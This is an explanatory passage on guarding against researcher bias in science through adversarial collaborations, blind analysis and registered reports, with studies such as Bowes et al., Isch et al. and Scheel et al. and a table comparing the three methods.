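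Bowes and colleagues tested claims on 2,012 people to find pairs that suited liberals and conservatives equally, such as one that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and one that state economies do better under Republican governors. A moderator who had not led research for any of the camps analysed the data. Across two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were slightly more rigid than liberals (d of about 0.05), and extremists were slightly more rigid than moderates on most measures. They concluded that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted.

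Dropping 43 of the 44 measures removed those that favoured a researcher's theory, but may also have removed those that best captured what a researcher meant by rigidity. A researcher who thinks conservatives are rigid in their need for certainty could reply that this study did not test that. The remaining measure has a problem too, because unbiased people with different prior beliefs should not always change their beliefs by the same amount, as the homework example showed. Bowes and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the claims and choosing sources that both sides trusted, but did not eliminate it.

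They also chose not to fix in advance how large a difference would matter, and let each researcher set a personal standard. This made agreement easier, but it gave up some of the protection against reinterpretation that Kahneman's protocol provides by making people say beforehand what would change their minds. The Cogitate consortium did set standards in advance, and its theorists still disagreed about the results, so stricter rules reduce reinterpretation but don't eliminate it.

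The extra effort is another obstacle. Most of the researchers surveyed by Isch and colleagues found adversarial collaborations harder than other projects of similar size, mainly because the two sides had to argue over every choice of method. However, conflicts were rare and mostly minor, and most participants thought the work was better than their other publications. All but two said they would do it again, nine of them with conditions such as choosing the opponent carefully. Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so these are only the views of people who finished.

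Adversarial collaborations also attract few volunteers. Isch and colleagues found only 18 projects to contact, going back to 1988, though they probably missed some. Researchers who suspect their theory is wrong have the strongest reason to refuse, and their theories most need testing. When someone refuses, Isch and colleagues suggest inviting that person's colleagues, who know the theory but have built less of their careers on it.

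Language models may make adversarial collaboration easier. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes a 2026 project, also led by Mellers, on how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. Language models sorted the two camps' claims and proposed experiments, which the researchers then refined. In the experiments, people did overestimate more in that case, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. The project had no comparison with an ordinary collaboration, so it does not show how much the models contributed.

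### Analysing data without seeing the result

A researcher who cannot find an opponent to work with can still guard against her own bias by using blind analysis. She makes every decision about the data before she learns how those decisions affect the result. Particle physicists have used the method for decades, and in 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other scientists to adopt it.

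Suppose the researcher who believes in homework has exam results from 40 schools and has to decide whether to exclude two that changed head teacher halfway through the year. If she knows that both set homework and did badly, she may find the change of head teacher a good reason to drop them. In a blind analysis, a colleague replaces the labels "homework" and "no homework" with "A" and "B", so she has to decide without knowing which answer the exclusion would favour. When she has finished the analysis, the colleague reveals the labels, and she reports the result even if she dislikes it.

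Hiding the labels may not be enough, because she can still see whether A and B differ, and someone who wants a publishable finding may prefer any difference to none. The colleague can hide any real difference by shuffling the scores among the schools until she has chosen a method. She might also guess the labels, for instance if one group contains far more schools from a district she knows requires homework.

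One arbiter whom Isch and colleagues surveyed used blind analysis in an adversarial collaboration. She did not know which condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results. This protects the analysis from the arbiter's opinions, but it cannot correct a study whose design favours one answer.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

Journals can also blind reviewers to a study's results by using registered reports. Researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis before they collect any data, and reviewers criticise the plan. A journal that accepts the plan promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow it. Like Celniker's participants who rated the methods first, these reviewers cannot mark down a study for an unwelcome result.

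*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper received support in 96% of the ordinary papers, but in only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure is too high to be an honest record of what psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, a common target, only 80% of the studies would succeed. Either failed studies go unpublished, or researchers adjust their analyses until something works, or they write the hypothesis after seeing the data. The 44% figure is about what one would expect if half of the hypotheses were true, given the same 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive.

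Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for replications of findings they already doubt, and such studies would fail more often in any format. Scheel and colleagues describe reduced bias as a plausible factor, not the proven cause. Journals did not assign papers to formats at random, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much of the gap the format caused.

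Adversarial collaboration, blind analysis and registered reports restrict different decisions:

| Decision | Adversarial collaboration | Blind analysis | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which test to run | An opponent must accept it | No restriction | Reviewers must accept it |
| How to analyse the data | Both sides agree, or the arbiter decides | The researcher decides without seeing the result | The researcher commits to a plan |
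| When to stop collecting data | Both sides agree | No restriction | The researcher commits to a plan |
| Whether to publish | Both sides promise in advance | No restriction | The journal promises in advance |
| What the result means | Each side may publish its own account | No restriction | Reviewers check the conclusions |

Reviewers of a registered report may share the researcher's assumptions, especially in a field where most people agree, but an opponent in an adversarial collaboration does not. A researcher can, however, submit a registered report without persuading a rival to spend a year on the study. Isch and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, partly because journal editors find a clear victory more exciting than a finding that both sides were half right. If the journal accepts the study before the results are known, neither side can improve its chance of publication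 by exaggerating how well the results support its view.
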